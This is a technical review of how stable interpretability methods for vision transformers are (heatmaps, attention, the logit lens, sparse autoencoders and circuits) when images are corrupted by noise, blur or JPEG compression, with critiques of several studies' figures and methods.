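Some results in the benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues should be read with caution. Occlusion's fixed sliding window does not by itself explain its sensitivity of exactly zero on ResNet-50, as they suggest, because the same window gave 0.467 on ViT-Base. Other fixed procedures, such as Integrated Gradients, also give different maps for different images. Their overall rankings are even less reliable, because two of the six metrics have identical values for every method on ImageNet, so one result counts twice, and Grad-CAM's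 average rank on ViT-Base is 2.17 in one table and 3.33 in another. They also say ViT-Base uses 32-pixel patches but list a checkpoint with 16-pixel patches, which undermines their comparison with CLIP as two models of the same architecture.

One finding that doesn't depend on those ranks is that Grad-CAM restored ViT-Base's confidence faster than any other method when the researchers revealed an image's pixels in order of importance. It scored 0.525, against 0.404 for Integrated Gradients, yet it was among the less stable methods on that model. A method can thus be good at finding the pixels that matter on clean images and still produce maps that change a lot, by some measures, when the image changes. Choosing a method only for its low sensitivity could mean choosing a worse explanation.

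### Variants of Grad-CAM

Sarkar and colleagues tested six class activation methods, meaning Grad-CAM and its relatives, on a ViT with 16-pixel patches and three convolutional networks. They used 1,000 images from each of five datasets. The JPEG qualities were 80, 50 and 10, and the Gaussian noise had standard deviations of about 0.02, 0.08 and 0.10, so the test includes compression as light as that of everyday photographs. On ImageNet, the products of consistency and responsiveness were:

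| Method | ViT, Gaussian noise | ViT, JPEG | ResNet-50, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.468 | 0.466 | 0.418 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.412 | 0.405 | 0.371 |
| HiResCAM | 0.368 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
| XGradCAM | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.235 |
| EigenCAM | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.216 |
| AblationCAM | 0.232 | 0.235 | 0.212 |

Grad-CAM++ ranks first for every network and dataset. The text describes these methods as less stable on the transformer because their scores vary more there. But the ViT's average scores on ImageNet are the highest of the four networks for all six methods, under both Gaussian noise and JPEG compression. Scores can vary more between images without being lower on average, so a user would want to know both the variation and the average.

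The score is the product of consistency and responsiveness, so it gives only a range for consistency, which reflects how much the ranking of regions changed. Responsiveness should lie between 0.5 (chance) and 1, so Grad-CAM's score of 0.405 under JPEG means a consistency between 0.41 and 0.81. The range for Grad-CAM++ is 0.47 to 0.93. Because these ranges mostly overlap, Grad-CAM++ may score higher because its maps change less when the prediction stays the same, because they change more when it doesn't, or both.

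The same arithmetic conflicts with the example pictures for EigenCAM, which builds its map from the main direction of variation in the activations and ignores the class score. The maps in those pictures barely change, so their consistency should be very high. But the product of consistency and responsiveness is 0.237, so if responsiveness is at least 0.5, consistency can be no more than about 0.47. Either the pictures are unrepresentative or the region rankings change more than is visible, which could happen if many regions have nearly equal scores.

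The scores differ little between types of corruption. For Grad-CAM on the ViT, the ImageNet scores range from 0.391 for adversarial attacks to 0.420 for salt-and-pepper noise, and Sarkar and colleagues report a spread of 0.05 to 0.07 for each score. The main tables also give one figure per corruption type, which combines JPEG at quality 80 with JPEG at quality 10. These tables are better evidence for a ranking of the six methods than for any claim about how much compression a heatmap can withstand.

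### Faithful ViT, a proposed remedy

Instead of choosing a steadier heatmap method, Hu and colleagues try to make the model's attention itself steadier. They call a transformer with this property a Faithful ViT. For every image $x'$ within a distance $R$ of the original image $x$, it has to meet two conditions:

- The $k$ patches with the most attention must overlap by at least a share $\beta$ with those of the original.
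- The predicted class probabilities must differ by at most $\gamma$, measured by the Rényi divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.

The second condition is necessary because attention values can keep the same order while their sizes change. Hu and colleagues give the example of the vectors (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 2), which have the same order but could lead later layers to different predictions.

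They prove that a small enough $\gamma$ guarantees an unchanged top class. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest class probabilities, their condition for a divergence of order 2 simplifies to

$$\gamma\le-\ln\left(1-p_1-p_2+\frac{4p_1p_2}{p_1+p_2}\right)$$

The maximum value of $\gamma$ is 0.79 when the two classes have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, but only 0.011 when they have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, because a tiny shift would then reverse their order.

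The method for meeting these conditions, denoised diffusion smoothing, needs no retraining of the transformer:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image.
2. Find the step of a diffusion model that corresponds to this amount of noise. A diffusion model learns to remove noise in many small steps. At step *t* its images consist of the original times $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ plus noise of variance $1-\alpha_t$, so the right step is the one where $\sigma^2=(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$.
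3. Multiply the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, and let the diffusion model remove the noise.
4. Give the result to the transformer, and take its attention and its prediction.
5. Repeat with new noise to make the result more robust. The paper mentions 100,000 repetitions as an example.

Adding noise can make a model steadier because it hides small differences between images. Two slightly different images become nearly indistinguishable once each has much larger random noise on top, so any later computation must treat them nearly alike. Hu and colleagues applied this to ViT, DeiT and Swin (a transformer that attends within local windows) and report greater robustness to adversarial perturbations than the alternatives on three datasets.

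The mathematical guarantee covers only changes far smaller than those caused by ordinary noise or compression. For two images with the same added noise, the order-2 divergence is $\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/\sigma^2$, and no later processing can increase it. Keeping it below $\gamma$ requires $\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\sigma\sqrt{\gamma}$. With the default $\sigma$ of 8/255 and the generous $\gamma$ of 0.79, the total distance can be at most 0.028. Spread over the 150,528 values of a 224-pixel colour image, that is a typical change of about 0.02 grey levels on the 0 to 255 scale. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers changes them by about 0.29 levels.

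The method could still help in practice where the guarantee doesn't apply. A diffusion model may well remove some of the sensor noise along with the noise from step 1. At the default setting, however, it is set to remove noise with a standard deviation of about 0.03, and noise of 0.15 is almost five times as strong. JPEG blocks are a different kind of damage, and a tester would have to measure whether denoising removes them or preserves them as if they were real edges.

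The name can also mislead, because the definition by Hu and colleagues doesn't require attention to match what the model computes. A model with steady predictions would pass even if its attention ranked the patches in the same order for every image. Their method also explains the noise, denoiser and transformer combined, so if a product uses the transformer alone to make predictions, the smoothed attention maps describe a different system.

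### Differences between methods that recur

The most consistent result about transformers is that Integrated Gradients is more stable on them than on ResNet-50. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar found that under strong noise it scored 0.768 on ViT-B/16 and 0.642 on ResNet-50, where higher is better. With very small changes, Kowsar and colleagues found sensitivities of 0.256 on the transformer and 0.350 on ResNet-50, where lower is better. The result is somewhat more convincing because the two groups used different measures and changes of very different strengths. Their results conflict on Grad-CAM, which was less stable on the transformer than on ResNet-50 in the noise test but more stable in the sensitivity test.

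Grad-CAM++ was more stable than Grad-CAM in two studies. Sarkar and colleagues found this on the ViT and all three convolutional networks. Repetto and colleagues found the same on four convolutional networks, using skin images with JPEG compression or speckle noise and measuring stability by both SSIM and density agreement. For transformers, the evidence comes only from the first study and is based on one combined score.

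Grad-CAM is usually steadier than Integrated Gradients by measures of rank or local shape, but usually less steady by distance. On compressed skin images, Grad-CAM had the higher SSIM on all four convolutional networks and the higher density agreement on three of them. On ViT-B/16, only the noise test compares the two methods by rank and shape. The difference there was 0.054, and the doubt about the Grad-CAM layer applies to it.

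Results for SmoothGrad conflict across studies. Repetto and colleagues found it the most stable of the leading methods, measured by distance, for their convolutional networks on skin images, while Kowsar and colleagues found it the least stable method on every network, also by distance. Combining it with Integrated Gradients reduced sensitivity on both transformers and on ResNet-50, but only one study tested the combination. LIME's last place also comes from a single study, which didn't check how much LIME varies between runs on an unchanged image.

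Sarkar and colleagues report the only usable scores for vision transformer heatmaps under JPEG compression of ordinary photographs, and those scores cover only relatives of Grad-CAM. Testing Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP on ViT-B/16 at JPEG qualities 90, 75 and 50 would fill the largest gap, if the results included retention rates and a floor computed from unrelated images. The test would need only published models and a few thousand photographs.

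## Testing attention patterns, layer-by-layer predictions and sparse features

Instead of using heatmaps, a tester can run a clean image and its corrupted copy through the same network, save the attention weights and tokens at every layer, and measure how much these differ between the two images. Researchers usually interpret the tokens with another tool, such as the model's own classifier or a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which may work less well on corrupted images.

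### Comparing attention weights

If $a$ is the list of 197 weights that a head of ViT-B/16 gives a token on the clean image, and $a'$ is the list on the corrupted copy, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a,a')=\frac{\sum_j a_j a'_j}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert a'\rVert}$$

This is 1 when the attention hasn't changed and 0 when the two lists have no token in common. Entropy describes a single list and measures how widely the attention spreads:

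$$H=-\sum_{j=1}^{197}a_j\ln a_j$$

Attention entropy is 0 when a head attends to only one token and 5.28 when it attends equally to every token. A head that attends equally to ten tokens has an entropy of 2.30, wherever those tokens are.

Suppose an image has four patches and the clean weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.94.

| Weights on the corrupted copy | Cosine similarity | Entropy |
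|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.69 | 1.39 |

In the top row, the attention has moved to another patch, but its entropy is unchanged. Cosine similarity drops in both rows, so it doesn't distinguish a move from a loss of focus. It therefore makes sense to report both measures.

Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated lists of weights can have a cosine similarity well above zero. For two lists drawn at random from an exponential distribution, it is about 0.5. As with heatmaps, the tester needs the score for pairs of different clean images as a baseline.

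Attention patterns should be compared head by head before averaging, because the average over heads stays exactly the same if two heads swap their patterns. The result for the class token should also be reported separately, because the classifier uses only that token, and it counts for about half a per cent of an average over all 197 tokens.

### Do transformers ignore damaged patches?

Two studies seem to disagree about what attention does when some patches are noisy. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, concluded that transformers can ignore naturally corrupted patches. Guo, Stutz and Schiele, in *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions*, found that noise on a tenth of the patches badly distracts attention.

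Gu and colleagues compared two small transformers with convolutional networks of similar size trained in the same way. They took 10,000 ImageNet photographs that both networks in a pair classified correctly and applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at the highest severity, to randomly chosen patches. The table gives the percentage of photographs that the networks then misclassified, averaged over the 15 corruptions.

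| Corrupted patches (of 196) | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| 96 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 14.6 | 31.6 |
| 160 | 22.1 | 43.4 | 35.8 | 56.4 |
| 196 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 55.9 | 61.3 |

DeiT-small still classified more than 92% of the photographs correctly when about half of each one was damaged. The explanation that its attention avoids the damage is much less well supported than the error rates. That explanation is based on attention rollout pictures of DeiT-tiny, in which damaged patches on the main object get less attention. Gu and colleagues measured how much adversarial patches attract the model's gradients, but they considered gradient maps too noisy to use for natural corruptions.

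Guo and colleagues tested RVT-Ti, a small transformer designed to be robust. They replaced the chosen patches entirely with random noise rather than just damaging them. In one example, replacing 10% of the patches cut the model's confidence in the correct class from 63.8% to 17.3%. (Their text also gives the drop as 56.5%, which doesn't match those figures.) In another example, the cosine similarity between clean and corrupted attention, averaged over the layers, was only 0.43. They also report significant shifts across the whole ImageNet validation set.

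The difference between damaging and replacing a patch explains most of the disagreement. When Guo and colleagues added noise to the same patches instead of replacing them, confidence fell by only 2.5%, even at the highest ImageNet-C severity. They note that this agrees with the earlier study. The added-noise result is the relevant one for JPEG compression and sensor noise, because both leave much of a patch's content in place.

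The two groups explain that result differently. Gu and colleagues think the model ignores damaged patches, whereas Guo and colleagues think the model still uses them because they keep enough information for it to relate them to their neighbours. Both explanations predict a small loss of accuracy, but a tester could choose between them by comparing the class token's total attention to the damaged patches with its total attention to the same patches in the clean image.

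A low cosine similarity alone doesn't show that noise has attracted attention. If a head gave the replaced patches no weight and kept its other weights in proportion, the similarity would be $\sqrt{1-s}$, where $s$ is the share of the squared weights that those patches held on the clean image. With evenly spread attention and 10% of the patches replaced, that is 0.95. A similarity of 0.43 would require those patches to have held about 82% of the squared weights, which is unlikely for a random tenth of the image. So in the example, attention probably moved onto the noise or shifted among the intact patches, but the similarity can't show which.

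Guo and colleagues' results also cast doubt on their view that unstable attention is the main reason transformers fail on corrupted images. Training RVT-Ti to keep its internal features similar when patches are replaced raised the similarity in their example from 0.43 to 0.91, but the model's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C fell only from 57.0 to 55.7. If unstable attention caused most of the errors, the gain would probably have been larger, unless attention stayed unstable under the ordinary corruptions, for which they report no attention measurements.

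Neither set of attention results provides much evidence about photographs that are noisy all over, because these have no intact patches for the model to attend to. DeiT-small misclassified 38.9% of the images when all 196 patches were damaged.

### The logit lens

The logit lens shows which class the model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. The tester takes the class token after layer $\ell$, written $c_\ell$, and applies the steps that normally follow the last layer, which are a normalisation (LN) and the classifier with weights $W$ and bias $b$:

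$$\text{scores}_\ell=W\,\text{LN}(c_\ell)+b$$

This treats the remaining layers as if they add nothing to the residual stream. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) applies the method to ViT-L/16 and uses only the class token, because the model learned to connect only that token with classes during pre-training.

To test the effect of corruption, researchers can plot the score or probability of the same class at every layer for a clean image and its corrupted copy. If the curves first separate at layer 10, the corruption has no visible effect on the class prediction before then. It may still have altered the model's internal representation much earlier, in a form that the classifier doesn't detect.

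*LookHere* (2024) uses a rank-based score called class identifiability, which is 1 when the correct class ranks highest and 0 when it ranks lowest. If the score falls evenly with rank, a class in 11th place out of 1,000 still gets 0.99, so the prediction can change while the score barely does. Probability shows such changes better, though it depends on how confident the model is in general.

Most criticism of the logit lens comes from work on language models. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that the lens shows what information is present at a layer, which may differ from what the model uses, and that later layers may overwrite the top prediction at layer 10. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens systematically favours some words over others until the end of the network. In two of the models it examined, the lens's top prediction in more than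 half the layers was often the input word.

A vision transformer has a similar problem in its first layers. The class token starts out the same for every image, so the lens initially gives every image the same top class. A photograph of that class would count as recognised before the class token had received any information from the image. It is safer to record the layer from which the correct class keeps the lead than the first layer at which it leads.

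The tuned lens reduces the bias by learning a small correction for each layer. Corrections learned from clean images may fit noisy images less well, so a worse prediction at layer 6 could come from the correction rather than the model. The plain logit lens avoids this problem because it has nothing to train.

### Encoding both images with one sparse autoencoder

To train an SAE for one layer, researchers collect many tokens from that layer. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, uses randomly sampled patch tokens from the residual stream. The encoder turns a token $x$ into a long list of feature activations $z$, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$. For the basic type, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the formulas

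$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The training loss $L$ penalises approximation error and, through $\lambda$, large activations, so most features are zero for any one token. The TopK type instead keeps only the *k* largest activations.

With a trained SAE, the test goes as follows:

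1. Freeze the SAE, including any averages or scaling factors from its training data.
2. Encode the clean image and the corrupted copy, and pair the patches by position.
3. For each pair of patches, compare the activations by cosine similarity and count how many active features the two have in common.
4. For each feature behind a finding, compare its activations across all the patches.
5. Compare the reconstruction error on the two images.

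With a TopK SAE, a feature can drop out because noise has strengthened other features, even if its own input is unchanged. The tester should therefore also record the feature's value before the TopK selection.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a feature in the first layer of a supervised ViT that detects an L-shaped corner when it fits the patch grid, but not when it is split between patches. If preparing the corrupted copy shifts the image by a few pixels, such a feature may fail because of the shift alone. A feature in layer 5 that responds to the foreheads of various animals might be less sensitive to small shifts, but this would need testing.

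Reconstruction error measures how much of a token the features leave out. It should be measured relative to the tokens' variance. Otherwise, if noise halved the length of every token, the squared error would fall to a quarter even if the SAE did equally well in relative terms. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* accepts an SAE only if it leaves less than 15% of the variance unexplained. If the unexplained share rose to 40% on noisy images, similar feature activations would be weak evidence that the model represents the clean and noisy images alike, because much of the difference might lie in the unexplained part.

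It is also possible to put the reconstruction back into the model and see how much its predictions suffer. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports the share of the loss that an SAE recovers:

$$\text{recovered}=\frac{\text{loss with the activations set to zero}-\text{loss with the reconstruction}}{\text{loss with the activations set to zero}-\text{original loss}}$$

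For two of its SAEs, on the MLP outputs of CLIP's first two layers, the share of loss recovered was 90% and 91%. But the reconstruction raised the loss from 3.41 to 3.50 in the first layer and from 3.41 to 4.52 in the second. The percentages are similar only because setting the activations to zero raises the loss far more in the second layer. Corrupting the images might also change the effect of zeroing, so a tester should report the loss with the original, reconstructed and zeroed activations.

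A low reconstruction error doesn't make the features meaningful. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on patch tokens from DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP. They found that the usual quality measures didn't correlate with one another or with a test of interpretability. In that test, one language model is given captions of image patches and a feature's activations, and generates a guess at the concept. A language model then uses the guess to predict the feature's activations on other images, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

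The same test could show whether a feature's name still fits when the images are corrupted. The tester would keep the concept found on clean images and use it to predict the feature's activations on noisy ones. The captions should come from the clean copies, because otherwise a low score might only reflect captioning errors caused by the noise.

### Why the SAE must stay the same

Two SAEs trained on the same clean images differ if their training starts from different random seeds, so differences between an SAE trained on clean images and one trained on noisy images may not come from the noise. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured how much the choice of seed matters for the effects of features on the model.

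Li trained five SAEs for each of three settings, all on the same 4,000 COCO photographs, and sampled 128 features from each SAE. Each feature got a partner in each of the other four SAEs, under a one-to-one matching that made the directions of the partners agree as closely as possible overall. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting. Li then removed a feature from every token of the layer, recorded how the model's output changed, and did the same with its partner. If the two changes are $\delta$ and $\delta'$, a pair passes when

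$$\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\le 0.25$$

with the sums taken over 500 new images. A partner with exactly half the effect in the same direction just passes.

| Setting | Pairs that pass (of 2,560) | Features that pass with all four partners (of 640) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 50 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 (70%) | 368 (57%) |

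When Li shuffled the partners, no pair passed, so the original pairs did not pass by chance. Similar directions do not guarantee that a pair will pass. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 pairs had closely matching directions in both the encoder and the decoder, but 208 of them failed.

In that setting, 88% of the pairs would look like failures even with no corrupted images. Someone who compared a clean-trained SAE with a noise-trained one might blame the noise. The exact percentages may not apply to other SAEs, because these had little training data and the layer 6 SAEs weren't very sparse, with 552 features active on a typical token.

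Broader conclusions can hold across random seeds. *SALVE* (2025) describes ten autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point and data order. Each learned a distinct set of features, but differences between classes in their sensitivity to editing appeared to come mainly from the underlying model. If the research question does require an SAE trained on noisy images, the tester should also train several on clean images, and attribute to noise only the differences that are larger than those between the clean-trained SAEs.

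Li also uses a cheaper measure that compares what two features add to the tokens of their own layer. When the SAE stays fixed, it reduces to a convenient score for one feature on clean and corrupted images:

$$1+r^2-2r\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the cosine similarity between the feature's activations on the clean patches and on the corrupted ones, and $r$ is the norm of the corrupted activation vector divided by the norm of the clean one. A feature that keeps its pattern but weakens to 60% of its strength scores 0.16, while one that keeps its strength but has a cosine similarity of only 0.8 scores 0.40. A low score means the feature adds nearly the same thing to the tokens as it did before corruption. It doesn't prove that the later layers use the feature in the same way, and testing that requires an intervention on the model.

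### Fine-tuning ViT-B/16 on blur and noise

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used attention entropy, the logit lens and SAEs on the same ViT-B/16 to study how training on corrupted images changes the model. They made six corrupted sets from 10,000 ImageNet validation images and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. Three sets had Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 4, and three had Gaussian noise at ImageNet-C severities 1, 2 and 4 (standard deviations of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.26). These are ordinary corruptions, despite the word "adversarial" in the title.

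On new blurred images, the base model and the blur-tuned models got these results:

| Model | Correct class ranked first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.9% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Tuned on blur 1 | 72.5% | 90.5% | 94.1% |
| Tuned on blur 2 | 74.4% | 92.2% | 95.3% |
| Tuned on blur 4 | 75.3% | 92.9% | 95.4% |

The tests used 1,000 images, so the last step, from 74.4% to 75.3%, is a difference of nine images. Gao and colleagues report the same pattern for models tuned and tested on noise.

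Fine-tuning brought many correct answers into the model's top ten that had not been there before. From the base model to the one tuned on the strongest blur, it removed 53% of the errors in the last column and 30% of those in the first. They conclude instead that fine-tuning mainly makes the model more certain of correct answers that were already near the top, because the first column rises most, but that column also had the most room to rise.

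The gains did not transfer between blur and noise. Models tuned on one did about as well as the base model on strong versions of the other. Accuracy on clean images also hardly changed. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* cites an earlier study that also found no benefit for corruptions missing from the training data. Although these results concern accuracy, they are a reason not to assume that a finding that holds under noise will also hold under compression.

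Using the logit lens, Gao and colleagues found that the correct class emerged at an earlier layer in the fine-tuned models, more clearly for blur than for noise. The advantage of the models tuned on the strongest corruption appeared in the middle to late layers. Each model's average emergence layer includes only images whose correct class ranked first at some layer, so the averages may cover different images. This probably doesn't explain the result, since the extra images a tuned model gets right are likely to be harder and would make its average later.

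A change in the classifier could explain part of it. Fine-tuning normally adjusts the classifier along with the layers, and the logit lens uses that classifier at every layer. Applying the base model's classifier to the tuned models' class tokens could test this.

The attention result has a more basic problem, because Gao and colleagues interpret the sign of their entropy difference inconsistently. They plot the difference in entropy between clean and corrupted images, which is negative in the early layers and positive in later ones. They take the negative values to mean that attention is more concentrated, and so has lower entropy, on corrupted images. This is right if they subtracted the clean value from the corrupted one. But for blur, they take the base model's high positive values to mean that its entropy is lower on blurred images, which is right only if they subtracted the corrupted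 value from the clean one.

| Definition of the difference | Early layers, corrupted images | Later layers, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| corrupted minus clean | attention more concentrated | attention more spread out |
| clean minus corrupted | attention more spread out | attention more concentrated |

The entropy difference is perhaps more likely to be corrupted minus clean, since that fits the paper's conclusion that blur-tuned models may focus on more specific patches. The figure captions don't make the definition clear, but the code or the raw entropies would quickly resolve it. Under either definition, corruption shifts the entropy in opposite directions in early and later layers. For blur, the later shift is largest in the base model. For noise, the base model stands out only around layers 2 to 5.

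For the last comparison, Gao and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each model on the output of its second-to-last layer. They encoded unseen images and their corrupted copies, then computed the cosine similarity between the activations for corresponding patches. With both types of SAE they tried, the distribution of similarities was nearly identical for the base model and the model tuned on the strongest blur. They infer that the gain in robustness may not depend on fundamental changes in what the model represents.

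The histograms support only the narrower claim that fine-tuning didn't make the patch features noticeably less sensitive to blur. Two models could have entirely different features and still produce the same histogram, because each similarity compares two images within one model. The histograms also cover only patches, while any improvement must ultimately appear in the class token.

The study offers no direct evidence about JPEG compression, since it includes only blur and noise, and the SAE plots show only blur. It also doesn't show whether features learned from clean images survive corruption, because the SAEs were trained on clean and corrupted images together and could have learned features for the damage itself.

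### SAEs trained only on clean images

No published study appears to have tested whether the features of an SAE trained on clean images stay the same when those images are JPEG-compressed or noisy, though several come close.

Olson and colleagues trained SAEs on the class tokens of ordinary ImageNet images and used the features to classify more unusual ones. With DINOv2, replacing the original tokens with SAE features raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, from 58.2% to 61.8%. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and sculptures, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 66.3%. An SAE trained on photographs may lack features for artistic styles, and might also lack them for compressed images. But the ImageNet-R images are not copies of the photographs, so the study can't show whether a feature responds differently when the same scene appears in another style.

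Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) include ImageNet-C in *SwordBench*, along with SAEs for CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. They treat the corruption as a concept, look for its direction in the model's final representation and subtract it. This tests how well one can detect and remove the trace of a corruption. A feature for stripes could still behave differently on the noisy image, whether or not the noise has its own direction.

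*Beyond Semantics* (2026) tests ImageNet-trained SAEs on three CLIP models by shifting the images slightly, rather than compressing them or adding noise. It finds that a few outlier tokens are highly unstable under these shifts. If noise also destabilizes them, they could lower the average stability across all patches, so reporting them separately would be sensible.

*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) examines whether a high reconstruction error indicates that steering a CLIP model through its SAE features is unreliable on unfamiliar images. The same question applies to JPEG compression. If the error rises before the features change, a tester could use it to find the JPEG quality at which an SAE becomes unreliable, without checking thousands of features individually.

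## Testing circuits on corrupted images

Comparing sparse features shows only what changes inside a model, whereas circuit researchers intervene by switching off most of the model and checking whether the rest still gives the answer. No published study appears to have tested a vision transformer's circuits on JPEG-compressed or noisy images. The closest result uses mild blur, and its main figures come from a convolutional network.

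### How researchers find a circuit

One approach is to score every component on photographs of a class and keep the highest-scoring ones. Anani and colleagues do this for ViT-B/16, where the candidates are the 768 output channels of each of the 12 MLP blocks, 9,216 in total. They score each channel by its relevance to the class, keep the same top fraction *K* in every layer and set the other channels to zero. All attention heads stay active in every circuit, so these circuits can't show which heads matter.

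In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) look for connections instead. Their method, Vi-CD, treats the heads and MLP blocks as points in a network, with a connection from each one to every later component that receives its output. All heads in a layer share one receiving point, which keeps the search manageable. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads then has 2,041 possible connections.

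Vi-CD decides which connections to keep by activation patching. It needs a photograph *x*, say of a zebra, and a counterfactual input $\tilde{x}$, the same photograph without the zebra. If $r_u$ is what component *u* adds to the residual stream, a later component *v* receives

$$\text{input}_v=\sum_{u\to v\ \text{kept}} r_u(x)+\sum_{u\to v\ \text{cut}} r_u(\tilde{x})$$

The search then works as follows:

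1. Start with every connection kept.
2. Cut one connection, so that it carries the activation from the photograph without the zebra.
3. If the zebra score hardly changes, leave the connection cut. Otherwise restore it.
4. Go on to the next connection, with all earlier cuts still in place.

The allowed change in the score was between 0.016 and 0.072 for the ViT-B classes listed. (The appendix states the rule in step 3 in reverse, which looks like a mistake.) On ViT-B, the circuits kept almost all of the accuracy with about 200 connections, fewer than 10% of the total. The best competing method needed roughly ten times as many for similar accuracy.

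In the Vi-CD paper, Żukowska and colleagues use "corrupted" for counterfactual images in which the object has been replaced with plausible background, not for noisy or compressed images. A segmentation program finds the object, and an inpainting program fills the gap. In a separate experiment on CLIP, they added misleading words to images. Weakening the circuit behind this attack cut its success rate from 39.1% to 2.8% for large text, which is good evidence that the circuit matters. But the words are meant to fool the model, so the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary image damage. They tested neither JPEG compression nor noise, and they leave the link between circuits and distribution shift to future work.

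Someone who adapts Vi-CD to noisy images should add the same noise to the photograph and its counterfactual. If only the zebra photograph is noisy, the two runs differ because of the noise as well as the zebra, and the search may keep connections that carry mostly noise. For JPEG, they should paint out the zebra before compressing both images. JPEG compresses each block separately, so blocks far from the zebra will be the same in both.

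### Transfer and rediscovery

A transfer test takes the circuit found on clean images and runs it on corrupted ones to check whether it is still enough to reproduce the model's behavior. A rediscovery test repeats the search on the corrupted images and compares the two circuits' components to check whether the search still finds the same circuit.

Researchers usually measure rediscovery with intersection over union (IoU), the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. This is the Jaccard overlap used for heatmaps.

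| Circuit found on noisy images | Shared connections | IoU | Clean circuit found again | New connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 connections | 6 | 6/12 = 0.50 | 60% | 2 |
| 5 connections | 5 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 50% | 0 |

Both rows have the same IoU, but only the larger noisy circuit contains connections that the clean circuit lacks. The smaller one is half of the clean circuit. Reporting the circuit sizes and the shared connections along with the IoU would show this difference.

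As with top-*k* overlap, chance alone gives larger sets a higher IoU. Two random circuits would have an IoU of about 0.05 if each contained 10% of the components, but about 0.54 if each contained 70%.

Even clean images don't always give the same circuit. Żukowska and colleagues searched for each class's circuit 20 times, using a different sample of 128 photographs each time, and the circuits for one class typically had an IoU of 0.6 to 0.8. Of the connections, 34.5% appeared in at least 90% of the runs. Connections from attention heads were the least stable, and smaller samples gave less consistent circuits. The researchers attribute the variation to redundancy. If two heads do the same job, the search can cut either one but must then keep the other.

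Rediscovery should therefore use noisy copies of the same photographs, and compare the IoU between the original and rediscovered circuits to the IoU between circuits from different clean samples. If both are 0.7, the noise has changed the circuit about as much as choosing other photographs would. If the noise had no effect, the first IoU would be 1, because a deterministic search finds the same circuit when repeated on the original photographs.

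A tester should also compare circuits for different classes. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) defines circuits as robust if those for the same class stay similar across kinds of images and those for different classes stay distinct. Failure of the first condition is "circuit drift", and failure of the second is "circuit entanglement". If the noisy beagle circuit resembles the clean basset circuit as much as it does the clean beagle circuit, a high IoU between the two beagle circuits would be misleading on its own.

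The overlap between two circuits is a poor substitute for testing whether they transfer. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measured both overlap and transfer on variants of the same task. In a Qwen model, the circuits for variants P3 and P8 of one task had an overlap of 0.46. On P8, the P3 circuit had a faithfulness of 39%, against 93% for P8's own circuit, a loss of 54 points. On P3, the P8 circuit had a faithfulness of 96%, against 108% for P3's own circuit, a loss of 12 points. These pairs were singled out because transfer failed both ways, but they show that one overlap score can go with very different losses. The same might well be true for clean and noisy images, though nobody seems to have checked.

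### Certified Circuits

Anani and colleagues address the dependence on example images directly. Their method, Certified Circuits, can be used with any search that takes a set of images and returns a circuit. For their vision experiments, it works like this:

1. Take 50 ImageNet validation photographs of one class.
2. Delete each photograph with a probability of 0.6, which leaves about 20, and find a circuit on the rest.
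3. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions. Each run is a vote for or against every component.
4. Include a component if it would be selected in more than 95% of such runs, and exclude it if it would be left out in more than 95%. Otherwise, abstain.

The final circuit leaves out the components on which the method abstains. The 95% refers to the true rate over all possible deletions, so a component needs somewhat more than 950 of the 1,000 votes to allow for sampling error. Because the scores for each photograph can be reused, the procedure takes only about 2.4 times as long as finding one ordinary circuit.

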